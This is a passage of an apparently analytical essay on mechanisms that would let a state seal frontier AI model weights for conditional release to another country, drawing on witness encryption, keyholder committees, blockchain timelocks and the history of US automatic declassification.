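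Some real events produce their own proof. Gailly and colleagues mention a 2018 scheme in which the witness comes from the Bitcoin blockchain. Adding a block takes so much computing that a long enough chain is good evidence that time has passed. But that is only another date trigger, and a cut-off produces no comparable proof. At best, A could lock K with a statement such as "there is a valid signature by the tribunal on the words 'A is in breach'". The tribunal's signature would then open the file directly, so A and B would no longer need keyholders. They would still need the tribunal, and anyone who stole its signing keys could open the file at once.

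This use also needs a stronger guarantee than the original definition, which protects the message only if the statement is false. A valid signature exists as a number from the day the tribunal creates its keys, even though nobody has calculated it yet, so the statement is true from the start and the original guarantee does not apply. The scheme therefore needs *extractable* witness encryption, in which anyone able to learn the message must also be able to produce the witness.

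Until recently, inefficiency alone ruled this out. Garg, Hajiabadi and colleagues (2025) called general-purpose witness encryption "highly inefficient". Hair and Sahai proved in *Witness Encryption via Prime-Order Generic Groups* (September 2026) that a general scheme was possible in an idealised model of the attacker, and they credit an OpenAI model with the main proof ideas. But according to *Praxis* (Tse, Vanjani and Vesely, 2026), sealing one short key that way would take more than 100 billion gibibytes, or tens of millions of times the size of A's weights.

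Two months later, *Praxis* reduced this to 7.88 gibibytes, less than half a per cent the size of the weights. The condition can be any program that checks a proof. Someone with a valid proof has to find one hidden whole number, which takes about 700 million tries on average. Without a proof, an attacker has to guess four such numbers at once, which takes about 2^101 operations by the best known method of this kind. Tse and colleagues calculate that sealing and opening would each take seconds on a laptop, and prove that the scheme is extractable under stated assumptions.

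Size and speed are therefore lesser obstacles than the risk of relying on a very new scheme for a file that A could never take back. Similar proposals have failed quickly. Earlier in 2026, *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs* (Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026) offered a more efficient version of a 2020 design. In August, *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026) presented attacks that had been tested in practice, and three of its four authors had helped to write the proposal. That month, *Cryptanalysis of a Candidate Witness Encryption Scheme for Affine Determinant Programs* (Jo, 2026) also presented an attack on the 2020 design. *Praxis* has much stronger proofs, partly checked by computer, but they cover only attackers who behave as the model assumes.

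*Praxis* depends on a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret random numbers from it could open every file sealed with the resulting public key. A could guard against this by taking part in a joint setup and erasing its own contribution. A has no such defence against a quantum computer, which could calculate the same secret from the scheme's elliptic curve, so *Praxis* has the same weakness as tlock for a seal of ten or fifteen years.

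### Who holds the key until then?

For now, A and B would have to leave the key with people or machines. Gailly and colleagues suggest a network like drand that signs the text of a condition instead of a round number. Their example, "currentRound > 100 && poolTokens > 999", combines a date with an amount of money. With such a network, A would seal K to the words "A has denied B access for 90 days", and the operators would sign those words when a smart contract recorded the 90-day denial. The signature would open K just as a drand signature opens a file sealed to a date. Quicknet signs only round numbers, so A and B would need another network.

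Unlike drand's operators, the operators of this network could refuse B alone, because a signature on a sentence about B opens only B's file. A could restore some protection by sealing copies for several countries to one shared condition, such as "A has suspended all foreign access for 90 days". The operators could then not refuse one of those countries without refusing all of them. But one false report would release the weights to all of them, and B would get nothing if A cut off B alone.

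In another design, A splits K among a committee, and a smart contract signals when the members should publish their shares. *Send Message to the Future?* (2024) describes such a system for release on a set date and extends it to other conditions. Anyone can check a published share, so the contract can reward members who publish a correct one and fine those who do not, but it cannot force them to publish because it never holds the shares.

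*Are Voters Willing to Collectively Secure Elections?* (2025) tested this kind of system with 40 people, who voted on a small question about a prize draw. Thirty volunteered to hold keys. People who gave more weight to goodwill were more likely to volunteer. Rewards had a weaker link with volunteering, and the prospect of losing a deposit put people off. Participants said they would be less willing to hold keys for controversial or political votes. A frontier AI model that two governments are fighting over would be far more controversial than a prize draw, so A and B could not rely on volunteers.

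They could pay keyholders and require large deposits. *Slashable Conditional Key Release*, a forum post by the developer of one such system, presents financial penalties as a practical substitute for witness encryption and reports two working test versions. But the deposits would have to match the value of the secret. If A's model were worth $8 billion to a thief who needed eight keyholders, the thief could offer each of them up to $1 billion. Few institutions could afford a deposit larger than that. Fining a keyholder also requires proof of the leak, and one who passes on a share in private may leave none.

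Wang (2026), in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths*, gives each custodian a piece, and every piece is required. The custodians release their pieces after a notary or an oracle confirms the event. Any custodian can cancel the arrangement by destroying its piece. Wang presents this as an advantage, for instance in planning an inheritance, but it would let A end B's guarantee by persuading a single custodian. B is better off with a threshold scheme, which still works if some keyholders fail or change sides.

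A single server could also control decryption. In *Stateless and Secure Delivery versus Payment across Blockchains* (2023), the encrypted key includes the address of the only contract that may ask for it. Before relying on the arrangement, the parties can ask the server for that address and a hash of the key, without seeing the key. This would help B in any design, because B's inspectors could compare the hash with one they recorded when A encrypted the weights, and so confirm that the sealed key was the right one. But whoever runs the server could refuse to answer or could sell the key.

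### Keys inside a chip

A and B might prefer to trust a machine rather than its operator. Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a *secure enclave*, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also sign a statement of which program is running there. A would put K into an enclave whose program releases K only after receiving a properly signed report that A has breached the agreement.

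The program must not treat silence as a breach, because whoever has the machine can unplug its network cable. The owner can also switch the machine off, so B would want copies in several countries. But if each copy held the whole of K, a thief would need to break only one. Researchers have extracted secrets from commercial chips of this kind, and a government that had the machine in its own laboratory could keep trying for years. If the manufacturer is in A's country, B also has to trust that A cannot make it certify a false program.

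A could reduce the risk of theft by splitting K among enclaves from different manufacturers. This would again rely on a committee, but the chips would make it harder for members to leak their shares.

The table compares these arrangements. It assumes 15 operators or committee members, of whom eight must act together.

| Who or what holds the key | Who can withhold it | Who can release it early | What outsiders can see |
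|---|---|---|---|
| Network that signs a condition | Any eight operators | Any eight operators | The signature, once someone publishes it |
| Committee under a contract | Any eight members | Any eight members | Which members have published their shares |
| Wang's custodians | Any one custodian | All the custodians, with the user's own credential | Nothing, unless someone publishes the notary's report |
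| Single decryption server | Its operator | Its operator | Which contract may ask for the key |
| One secure chip | Whoever controls its power and network | Anyone who breaks the chip | Which program the chip says it is running |

In the committee and single-server designs, K ends up on the public blockchain, so A would need to encrypt it with B's public key first, as with tlock.

### Who tells the contract what happened?

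A false report can make any of these designs release the weights wrongly, even if the design itself works perfectly. Wang assumes that the notary or oracle reports correctly, and lists manipulated oracles among the weaknesses of smart contracts.

The simplest oracle is a *data feed*. Several reporters each submit a value for the same quantity, such as an exchange rate, and the contract takes the middle value. With 15 reporters, eight would have to lie to set the result to whatever they liked. Data feeds suit facts that many people can measure independently. For example, the servers that test B's AI service could act as a feed by each reporting once a day whether the service had worked. But a feed doesn't help if the reporters share a mistake, or if measurement can't answer the question.

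An *optimistic oracle* can handle questions in ordinary language. Someone makes a claim and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set time, the contract treats the claim as true. If somebody does object, people who own the system's digital tokens vote, and the losing side forfeits a deposit. The blockchain project UMA runs such an oracle. Few claims need a vote when most are obviously true and go undisputed.

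A would always dispute a claim that could make it lose a frontier model, because the deposit would be trivial by comparison. The token holders would therefore decide every case. Suppose the tokens are worth $200 million in total and the owners of a fifth of them usually vote. Someone who bought a little over $40 million worth from people who do not vote could outvote everybody else. The price would rise as they bought, but a state that wanted the weights, or wanted to keep them locked, could easily pay several times that amount.

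Honest voters would have trouble too. Such systems usually reward people for voting with the majority, so each voter tries to guess what the others will say. The truth is the natural guess when the facts are plain, but voters may have no obvious answer to settle on when the question is whether A had a lawful reason to suspend B. They are also not chosen for their knowledge of treaties.

The contract itself may contain a mistake. A faulty rule about leap years or missed reports could stay in force for as long as the weights are sealed if nobody can change the contract, but anyone who can change it can also change the condition for releasing the weights. A and B could require both their signatures for any correction, but A could refuse to sign a fix for an error that helped it.

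### Ninety days without lawful cause

Suppose A and B agree to release K if "A has denied B access for 90 days without lawful cause". A machine can check some parts of this condition, but others require judgement.

| Words | What a machine can check | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | Whether a request carries B's registered digital signature | Who speaks for B after a coup or an occupation |
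| "access" | Whether the service answered and passed an agreed test | Whether a slower or more restricted service still counts |
| "for 90 days" | Whether the daily reports add up to 90 | Nothing, if the agreement says how to count |
| "A has denied" | Whether a request reached A and no answer came back | Whether A, an attacker or an accident was responsible |
| "without lawful cause" | Whether B's payment arrived on time | Whether A's reason is one that the agreement allows |

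The conditions in the first three rows are mostly suitable for automation. The contract could use the records of the neutral relays described earlier to count the failed days. Blockchain clocks can be off by a few minutes, but that hardly matters over 90 days.

"Lawful" is the hardest word in the release condition to define. If the US suspension of June 2026 had lasted 90 days, nobody would have disputed that foreign customers had lost the service, but the US government would have called its order lawful. If the clause refers to A's own law, A can excuse any cut-off by passing a new law. The agreement therefore needs its own list of permitted reasons, such as a secret AI programme in B or a safety fault that also stops A's own citizens from using the model.

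Even with such a list, somebody has to decide whether the facts fit it. A might claim to have satellite pictures of a hidden data centre in B but refuse to publish them for fear of revealing what its satellites can do. A program or a group of anonymous token holders cannot weigh that claim, but a tribunal could examine the pictures in private. Wang also mentions "jurisdictional ambiguity" as a weakness of contract triggers, and A and B would need to agree in advance whose ruling counts.

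They could appoint five arbitrators, each with a signing key, and have the contract act on any ruling signed by at least three. A and B might choose two each, with a neutral body choosing the fifth and filling any seat that A or B left empty. Otherwise A could prevent a ruling by refusing to name its arbitrators. The machine-readable parts of the clause would still be useful. With an agreed record of requests and failures, the arbitrators would only have to decide who caused the cut-off and whether the reason was allowed.

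The agreement must also specify what happens if the arbitrators never rule. If K stays locked until three arbitrators sign for B, A gains from every delay. If the contract orders release after 90 recorded days unless three arbitrators have signed for A, B gains from delay instead, and A could lose its model because the tribunal was slow. A and B have to choose between these rules when they sign the agreement. The contract can then apply either rule without further input from them, though the keyholders still have to obey it.

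## Can a waiting period let a release be cancelled without becoming a veto?

Even after the arbitrators have ruled correctly that A is in breach, A and B may have good reason to cancel the release. A waiting period between the ruling and the handover of the key would give someone time to cancel it. But anyone who can cancel a release that both sides would regret might also cancel one that B is owed.

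Developers of decentralised finance (DeFi) face a similar problem. DeFi uses smart contracts to lend, trade or hold money without a bank. Users sometimes need to change the contracts' code, but a malicious change could empty every account within seconds. Many projects therefore have a *governance timelock*, a compulsory wait between approving a change and carrying it out. The *cancellation window* is the part of that wait when named parties can still stop the change.

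### How a governance timelock works

OpenZeppelin publishes standard code that many such projects copy. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* describes four states that an action can be in:

1. **Unset.** Nobody has scheduled the action, or somebody has cancelled it.
2. **Waiting.** A *proposer* has scheduled it, and the minimum delay is running.
3. **Ready.** The delay is over, and an *executor* can carry the action out.
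4. **Done.** The executor has carried it out.

Until the action is carried out, a *canceller* can return it to the unset state. A proposer can then schedule it again, but the delay starts over. An administrator assigns these roles, and OpenZeppelin advises any outside administrator to give up the role once the system is running. Changing the delay requires the same wait as any other action, so A could not extend a 30-day wait to 30 years on day 29, nor could B cut it to zero.

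Owners of COMP tokens vote on changes to Compound, a lending system that held $18.5 billion in October 2021. A proposal needs the backing of 25,000 tokens. According to Compound, a two-day review comes first, then three days of voting. If a majority is in favour, with at least 400,000 votes, the change waits two more days in the timelock, after which anyone can carry it out. B should insist that anyone can carry out the release too, because if only A could, A could block it by doing nothing.

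The waiting period gives users time to inspect a change and withdraw their money if they dislike it. Compound calls this a "time-delayed, opt-out" system. Compound also has a Pause Guardian, which can switch off four functions in an emergency but cannot stop users from repaying their loans and withdrawing their money.

A has no such exit, because B already holds the encrypted weights. During the wait, A could restore B's service or warn software companies to fix flaws that the model might exploit. But unless somebody has the power to cancel the release, the key is still released when the wait ends.

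### A wait in the wrong place

Beanstalk was a DeFi project that issued Bean, a token meant to stay worth about a dollar. Its ordinary proposals took effect only after voting closed. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) describes an emergency route that needed only a 24-hour wait and about two-thirds of the votes.

 

Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* explains that this route let someone vote on a proposal and carry it out in a single transaction. An attacker could therefore use a *flash loan*, which needs no collateral because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. On 17 April 2022, once a malicious proposal had been public for a day, the attacker who wrote it borrowed about $1 billion and gained nearly 80 per cent of the votes. The attacker then approved the proposal, emptied Beanstalk's pools and repaid the loan.

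The proposal used in the Beanstalk theft claimed to donate money to Ukraine, and nobody stopped it during the day it was public. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets. *SoK* (2024), a survey of 28 such incidents by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, puts the total damage at about $182 million. Fortune (2022) reported that Bean fell to about 6.5 cents.

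Beanstalk had a waiting period, but it came before the decisive vote, so nobody had time to react once the attacker had a majority. Pahari (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, calls this a governance attack because it exploits the decision-making rules and would work even if the code had no bugs.

A needs the wait to start when the arbitrators rule, however long the case has already taken. A should also be wary of exceptions. B might ask for an immediate release if war seemed likely, since a wait could then be fatal. But anyone who wanted the weights early would try to meet or fake the emergency condition, and the 30-day wait on the ordinary route would not protect A.

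### A wait that delayed a repair

Compound had the opposite problem in 2021. A change to how it paid out COMP rewards took effect on 29 September, and a bug let some users claim far too much. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that evening that users had already claimed about 168,000 tokens, worth around $50 million. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had the controls to stop the payments and that any change would take seven days.

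Within hours, a community member proposed switching off the rewards. Token holders approved the proposal, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other programs that relied on Compound. A different repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021).

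By then, users had wrongly claimed about 363,000 tokens and returned 163,000 of them. The other 200,000 were worth about $60 million at the roughly $300 price in Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*. More than half of the wrongful claims came after the bug was public.

The timelock accounted for only two days of the seven-day delay to the repair, and review and voting took up the rest. The same process had failed to catch the bug, approving the faulty change with 729,781 votes in favour and none against.

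A and B could make the same mistake. Suppose a program is wrongly counting lost days and will order a release in ten days. If every correction has to wait 30 days, the key will be released before the correction takes effect. Someone must therefore be able to pause a release in less time than it takes to complete one.

### Councils that can act within hours

Many blockchain projects give emergency powers to a small group. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, compared 52 emergency interventions. A few people with keys typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes, and a council with a formal mandate took 60 to 90 minutes. General votes took days to weeks. The sample contained only nine council cases and five votes, so these times are rough, but either kind of small group could easily act within a 30-day window.

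It would suit A and B to let a few people pause the release for some days while a larger or more balanced body decides whether to cancel it. The Sui blockchain divided a decision in a similar way in May 2025, after thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on it. The operators of Sui's computers quickly froze $162 million by refusing to process transactions from two of the thieves' addresses. The owners of Sui's tokens then voted to recover the money, with 90.9 per cent of the voting stake in favour.

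However, these councils often act after a theft has begun, and can sometimes reverse it. In November 2025, a seven-member group at StakeWise, another DeFi project, recovered $20.7 million by destroying the tokens in a thief's account and issuing replacements. Nobody could undo the release of decrypted weights in this way, so A's council would have to act before the keyholders sent the key.

Emergency powers that expire can leave a system unprotected. Balancer, a trading system, let its team pause certain pools only during a fixed period after their launch. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools, but its power to pause the older ones had expired and the attack on them succeeded. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers end only once a system has passed agreed safety tests.

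Temporary powers can also become long-lasting. OpenZeppelin says its code offers an optional guardian who can cancel a proposal at any stage, and Compound has given this role to a group of community members. One proposal on the voting website Tally would have renewed the group's power for six months, to September 2025. A later one asked for twelve months, and another asked for a term lasting until February 2030. B should be cautious about a canceller whose term A can extend without B's consent.

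### Where the window can go

A cancellation window works only while people or machines still hold something that B needs, so A cannot add one to a time-lock puzzle or a tlock file that B already has.

A could split K into two parts, seal one with tlock and leave the other with keyholders. The keyholders could not open the file early without the tlock part, and they could withhold their part if somebody cancelled the release. But B would then depend on the keyholders again, because any window for cancelling the release lets somebody stop the file from opening.

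The keyholders also have more freedom than a DeFi timelock allows. OpenZeppelin recommends that the timelock contract hold the money it protects, so nobody can spend it without waiting. A contract cannot keep K secret, so the keyholders hold it instead, and the rules for cancelling work only if enough of them follow those rules.

Some DeFi systems also make an approved action lapse if nobody carries it out in time. For example, a proposed Compound treasury scheme on Tally gives withdrawals a seven-day expiry after a two-day wait. B should refuse such a clause, because slow keyholders could force B to restart the whole case.

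### Four rules for cancelling

The table assumes that the keyholders follow the rule.

| Who may stop the release | Who can defeat the guarantee | Who can prevent a regretted release |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | A alone | Either A or B |
| A and B together | A, if it can force B to consent | A and B together |
| A third-party panel | Enough panel members to cancel | The same members, even if B objects |
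| Objectors, who may only postpone it up to a total limit | Nobody, by objecting | Nobody permanently |

If either side may cancel, B has no guarantee, because A would cancel every release. A could then cut B off without risking its weights, gaining 10 on the earlier scale with no expected loss.

Requiring both A and B to agree to a cancellation protects B much better, and still allows some regretted releases to be stopped. If a storm sets off the trigger, B may accept restored service instead of the weights. If an invader is about to capture B's private key, B will want to cancel and A will consent. But if a coup has installed a hostile government in B, that government can refuse.

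A could also pay B to agree to cancel the release. Suppose the weights are worth 30 to B, and their release would cost A 50. Any payment between 30 and 50 leaves both better off than a release. A would still lose by cutting B off, because it would gain 10 from the cutoff and pay B at least 30. However, B would have a reason to provoke a release to collect the payment, and A could threaten B instead of paying.

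Such bargaining took place at Indexed Finance, a small DeFi project, in November 2023. An attacker bought enough votes to take over the project's remaining funds, but members had already proposed locking those funds away forever, and their proposal would take effect first. Neither side wanted the funds locked, so the attacker called off the attack in return for about $10,000, according to Feichtinger and colleagues.

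A panel could stop a release to a hostile government in B only because it can overrule B, and any body with that power can also defeat B's guarantee. Feichtinger and colleagues make a similar point about DeFi guardians, who can end up deciding which proposals succeed. A and B can make misuse harder by requiring more votes to cancel. Suppose there are five members, A has a 20 per cent chance of winning over each one improperly, and each has an 80 per cent chance of voting to cancel when the danger is real.

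| Votes needed to cancel | Chance that A can block a proper release | Chance that the panel stops a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |

Requiring a fourth vote makes improper cancellation much less likely, but the panel would then stop fewer dangerous releases. Even with three votes, the panel would hardly weaken deterrence. If the release would otherwise work 90 per cent of the time, the risk of improper cancellation lowers that to about 85 per cent, far above the 20 per cent needed to deter A in the earlier example. These figures assume that the members decide independently. A government that can threaten one member may be able to threaten them all, which would raise the risk.

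The panel also needs staff whose job is to watch for a release. In an earlier attack on Indexed Finance, the attacker sold the tokens that supported a malicious proposal before voting ended. Anyone could then have cancelled the proposal, but nobody did, and it failed only because enough people voted against it.

The last option is to let objectors postpone the release but not cancel it. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a DeFi veto that only prolongs a vote, and suggest making vetoes expensive to discourage misuse. Lido, which pools its users' ether to earn rewards, later went further with a system called dual governance. Users who object to a decision can lock up their tokens, and the more they lock up, the longer the decision waits.

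A and B could adapt this by letting A and five neutral states each object once, with each objection delaying the release by 30 days. A could delay the release by a month alone, or by six months if all five neutral states also objected. The limit has to apply to the total delay, because otherwise A could keep asking for extensions, as governments have done with secret files. A could also pay B for each day of delay.

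A six-month postponement might allow enough time to repair a broken link, negotiate a settlement or fix software that the model could attack. It would not help if the danger were permanent, as with a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Postponement also extends B's time without service. If the trigger requires 90 days without service and the ordinary waiting period is 30 days, six more months would leave B without service for 300 days. To prevent this, the agreement could let A postpone the release only while A provides B with a working service.

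A and B could combine these rules. After a ruling against A, the key would go to B in 30 days, and A could add another 30 by restoring the service. A and B could cancel the release together at any time. If B objected, a five-member panel could cancel it only with four votes, so any two members could block the cancellation by refusing. If the panel failed to meet or could not agree, the keyholders would send the key by day 60.

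## What happened to automatic declassification deadlines?

A cap on postponement protects B only if A cannot raise the cap. The US government accepted a similar limit in 1995, when President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most historically valuable secret records once they were 25 years old, even if no one had reviewed them. He and his successors then moved the deadline three times.

Before 1995, most classified records stayed secret indefinitely. David (2013), in *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, puts the total since the Second World War at many billions of pages. Clinton's Executive Order 12958 gave agencies until April 2000 to deal with the old records. It covered only those marked for permanent keeping, about 8 per cent of the total. In his accompanying statement, Clinton (1995) promised that large-scale declassification would no longer depend on having enough people for "a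 line-by-line review".

### The 25-year rule and its exceptions

President Obama replaced that order in December 2009 with Executive Order 13526, which was still in force in August 2026. Section 3.3, in the text on the National Archives website, works in stages:

1. A record loses its classification on 31 December of the year it turns 25.
2. Before then, an agency can exempt specific information on nine grounds: intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, codes, advanced weapons technology, current war plans, foreign relations, the protection of leaders, weak points in emergency plans or installations, and laws or treaties that forbid release.
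3. The agency can also exempt a whole *file series*, a set of records kept together, if the contents "almost invariably" fall under those grounds.
4. Exempted records face a second deadline at 50 years. The identities of human sources and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction can stay secret beyond it, and agencies can propose other exemptions in "extraordinary cases".
5. A third deadline follows at 75 years, and agencies can propose exemptions from that one too.

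An agency must propose an exemption at least a year before the deadline, explain it, and name a date or event for eventual release. A panel of officials from several departments can reject the proposal. The agency head can then appeal to the president, and the information stays secret while the appeal is pending.

Many documents contain information from more than one agency, and each agency with an interest may get its own review, called a *referral*. If an agency doesn't answer the National Declassification Center within a year, its part of the document loses its classification. However, the year begins only when the Center sends the referral, and the Center decides when to send it.

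The White House's *21st Century Government* said the 2009 order established "the principle that no records may remain classified indefinitely". However, the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) lists 32 agencies, commands and other bodies that can withhold some information past 25 years. Of these, 29 can withhold some past 50 years and seven past 75. The US Mint is one of the seven, under the exemption for information about weak points in installations. The order sets no outer limit on the release dates that agencies propose for information withheld past 75 years.

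The newest name on the list is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It dates from 2005, so its own oldest records will not reach the deadline until the end of 2030, but it already has exemptions on five grounds. Another recent change favours release by waiving the requirement that other agencies consult the State Department about most of its information from 2006 or earlier, according to *ISOO Notice 2026-03* (2026) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). ISOO also issued new procedures for the appeals panel in 2026. Wider reform has stalled, and talks led by the National Security Council continued through 2024 without producing a new policy, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

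### How the deadlines moved

The first deadline covered an estimated 1.5 billion pages. Many agencies took years to set up a programme, and David found that almost none released records in bulk with little or no review. In November 1999, five months before the deadline, Clinton extended it to October 2001 for records involving one agency and to April 2003 for those involving several.

Few agencies could meet those dates either. In March 2003, President George W. Bush moved the deadline to the end of 2006, with three more years for records involving several agencies. Obama signed his order on 29 December 2009, two days before those three years ran out. The order replaced the fixed date with time limits that run from each referral.

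Bush's order also added new grounds for delay, which could be combined. David gives the example of an army microfilm from 1962 that also contained State Department information. It got five extra years for being microfilm and three for containing a second agency's information, so its deadline moved from the end of 2006 to the end of 2014, when it would be 52 years old.

Exempting whole file series kept far more records out of automatic declassification. In 1998 the White House approved such exemptions for ten agencies, including 94.5 million pages at the CIA, or 60 per cent of the CIA records subject to the rule. The FBI had obtained an exemption for all its records in October 1995, on the ground that releasing them would almost always violate privacy law. It gave up the exemption in 2006, after a preliminary review of its older files showed that it did not need one that broad.

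The deadlines still made agencies start work on files they had left alone for decades, even though presidents kept moving the dates. The National Archives estimated that agencies declassified over a billion pages from October 1995 to September 2004, whereas earlier procedures had released records only in small quantities. By 2011 the reported total was about 1.3 billion, out of perhaps 2.5 billion pages that had come under the rule. David doubts the exact count, because several agencies may have counted the same document.

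### How much gets through review?

Agencies reviewed 64.6 million pages in the 2014 fiscal year and declassified 27.8 million, or 43 per cent, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President FY2014* (2015). In the 2016 fiscal year they reviewed 102.2 million and declassified 43.9 million, again 43 per cent, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). These totals include repeat reviews of records that agencies had already exempted, so the share may be higher for records reaching 25 years for the first time.

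The share varies widely between agencies. The table uses David's figures for 1995 to 2011, though those for the last two agencies stop at 2006.

| Agency | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 102 million | 86 million | 84% |
| Navy | 592 million | 371 million | 63% |
| CIA | 170 million | 37 million | 22% |
| Department of Energy | 15 million | 1 million | 7% |
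| National Security Agency | 48 million | 38 million | 79% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 1.5 million | 71,000 | 5% |

Some of this reflects what the files contain, since the National Reconnaissance Office runs spy satellites and the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons. But the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and also does secret work, declassified nearly four-fifths of what it reviewed. The review method also matters. The CIA blacks out sensitive passages, while the other agencies withheld a whole document if a single word still needed protection.

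Obama's National Declassification Center had until the end of 2013 to finish processing a backlog at the National Archives, initially estimated at 400 million pages. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*, it had finished less than 5 per cent after 18 months, although 92 per cent of the 18 million pages it had reviewed became public. By the end of 2012 it had fully processed almost 94 million pages and released 57 million, or 61 per cent. The release rate probably fell because the center had begun with the easier files.

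Price (2013), in *New From NARA*, puts the mid-2013 count at more than 118 million of 357 million pages. Government Executive (2013) reported that the Center was on schedule to determine which pages were suitable for release by the end of the year. But David says the Center did not expect to have those pages ready for readers in time. At the pace of the previous six months, the remaining 239 million pages would have taken another five years.

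### The Kennedy assassination records

In October 1992, Congress set a firmer deadline for one collection, requiring the government to publish every record on the assassination of President Kennedy in full within 25 years. Only the president could postpone a release beyond October 2017, by certifying that an identifiable harm to defence, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations outweighed the public interest. Agencies could not exempt their own files, and no president could rewrite the deadline as Clinton, Bush and Obama rewrote theirs.

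But the law did not limit how often a president could postpone release. When the deadline came, President Trump released some of the files and gave the agencies six more months to review the rest. In April 2018 he extended the deadline to October 2021. President Biden postponed it again in 2021 and 2022, while releasing thousands of documents. In March 2025, more than seven years after the original deadline, Trump ordered the release of the records that were still classified.

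Even that order could not release everything, because the 1992 law does not override the secrecy of tax returns or the conditions that donors attached to their papers. Officials also exposed the Social Security numbers of living people by publishing files without the deletions that reviewers had made in earlier releases.

Both sides of the debate over automatic release can cite this case. Two presidents postponed release a total of four times, which shows how easily "identifiable harm" can be interpreted broadly. The exposed numbers show what can happen when reviewers no longer have time to do their job.

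### Who should decide what is still dangerous?

The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* defends long exemptions for human sources and weapons design. A source recruited at 30 would be only 55 when the file opened 25 years later, and might still live in the country they had informed on. Knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon can remain dangerous for much longer.

The clearest documented failure came in the 1990s, when reviewers sometimes failed to recognise protected data on atomic weapons and declassified it by mistake. Some of it reached the public. The files did contain dangerous records, but it is unclear how dangerous they were, because David does not report what damage the mistaken releases did. In 1998 Congress passed an amendment by Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott that requires specially trained staff to check files page by page unless the files are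 "highly unlikely" to contain such data. Very few file series have qualified for the exception, and the extra check was the main reason the Center expected to miss its 2013 deadline.

Outsiders can rarely judge whether releasing a withheld record would have done harm, because they cannot see it. The Center found 4.5 million pages of specially protected intelligence material in its backlog and decided that it could release none of them. That decision may have been careful, or it may have been too cautious for papers at least 25 years old.

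Critics object that the agency with an interest in secrecy both proposes the exemption and conducts the review. It faces blame if a release causes harm, but little if a harmless paper stays classified for another decade. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created to advise on declassification, described reviewers as working in "a culture of caution". In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board urges early release of two sets of records from the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001: a 7,000-word summary of what presidents were told about al-Qaeda, and seventeen interview transcripts. The board can only recommend their release, though it says the commission itself wanted them published.

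### What a deadline in law leaves with A

Automatic declassification changes a record's legal status but does not require the agency to send it to the National Archives. David found that the CIA and the National Security Agency could keep all their records for 50 years, and that the Archives could not compel agencies to hand over even overdue files. According to the National Archives' *NDC Release Lists* (2026), even fully declassified records may need another review before anyone can read them. Someone waiting to read a record can tolerate these delays, but B needs a working model soon after A cuts off access.

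Suppose A promised by treaty to hand over its weights after ten years, with the exceptions that US law allows for old files. A could easily fit a frontier AI model under several of the nine grounds. The model might help someone make a weapon, or find weak points in important computer systems, as Mythos 5 was already doing for its users in 2026. A could apply for an exemption, appeal if a panel refused, and keep the weights throughout. A later government could also try to change the rules if they became inconvenient.

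With a tlock file, A has no exemption to apply for, and a new law in A does not change the round number. To block the release, A would have to stop enough of the network's operators from signing.

The same arrangement rules out a review at the time of release. A's engineers can inspect the model until the day they seal it, but they cannot know then which of its abilities will look dangerous ten years later, and nobody can remove a dangerous ability from the encrypted copy once B holds it. Declassifiers have 25 years of hindsight, and can black out a name or withhold one file while releasing the rest. If they withhold a record by mistake, they can release it the following year.

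When Congress responded to the nuclear mistakes of the 1990s with an amendment in 1998, most of the old files were still in government vaults, so the new checks could protect them. If other people had held encrypted copies with a key due for release in April 2000, the same amendment would not have stopped anyone from opening them.

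## Is a more reliable release worth losing the chance to stop it?

A legal deadline lets A keep its weights if they turn out to be dangerous, but also if A merely wants to break its promise. An irrevocable seal prevents A from keeping them in either case. Designs with keyholders, arbitrators or panels fall in between, because anyone able to stop a release that both sides would regret could also stop one that B is owed.

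### What is the chance to stop worth?

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain and waiting brings new information. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to Claude Henry, who published on it the same year.

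Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. A government that waits can still build if it finds that few people value the land, but once it builds, it cannot bring the wilderness back if it finds that many people valued it. A planner who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving misses this difference and will tend to build too soon.

Suppose, for illustration, that B's restraint is worth 10 units to A, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will find the sealed model dangerous before the release date. Releasing a dangerous model would do A 100 units of harm. If A seals the weights irrevocably, it expects to gain 10 − (0.05 × 100) = 5. If it can cancel the deal when the model turns out to be dangerous, it expects to gain 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The chance to stop is therefore worth 4.5 units to A.

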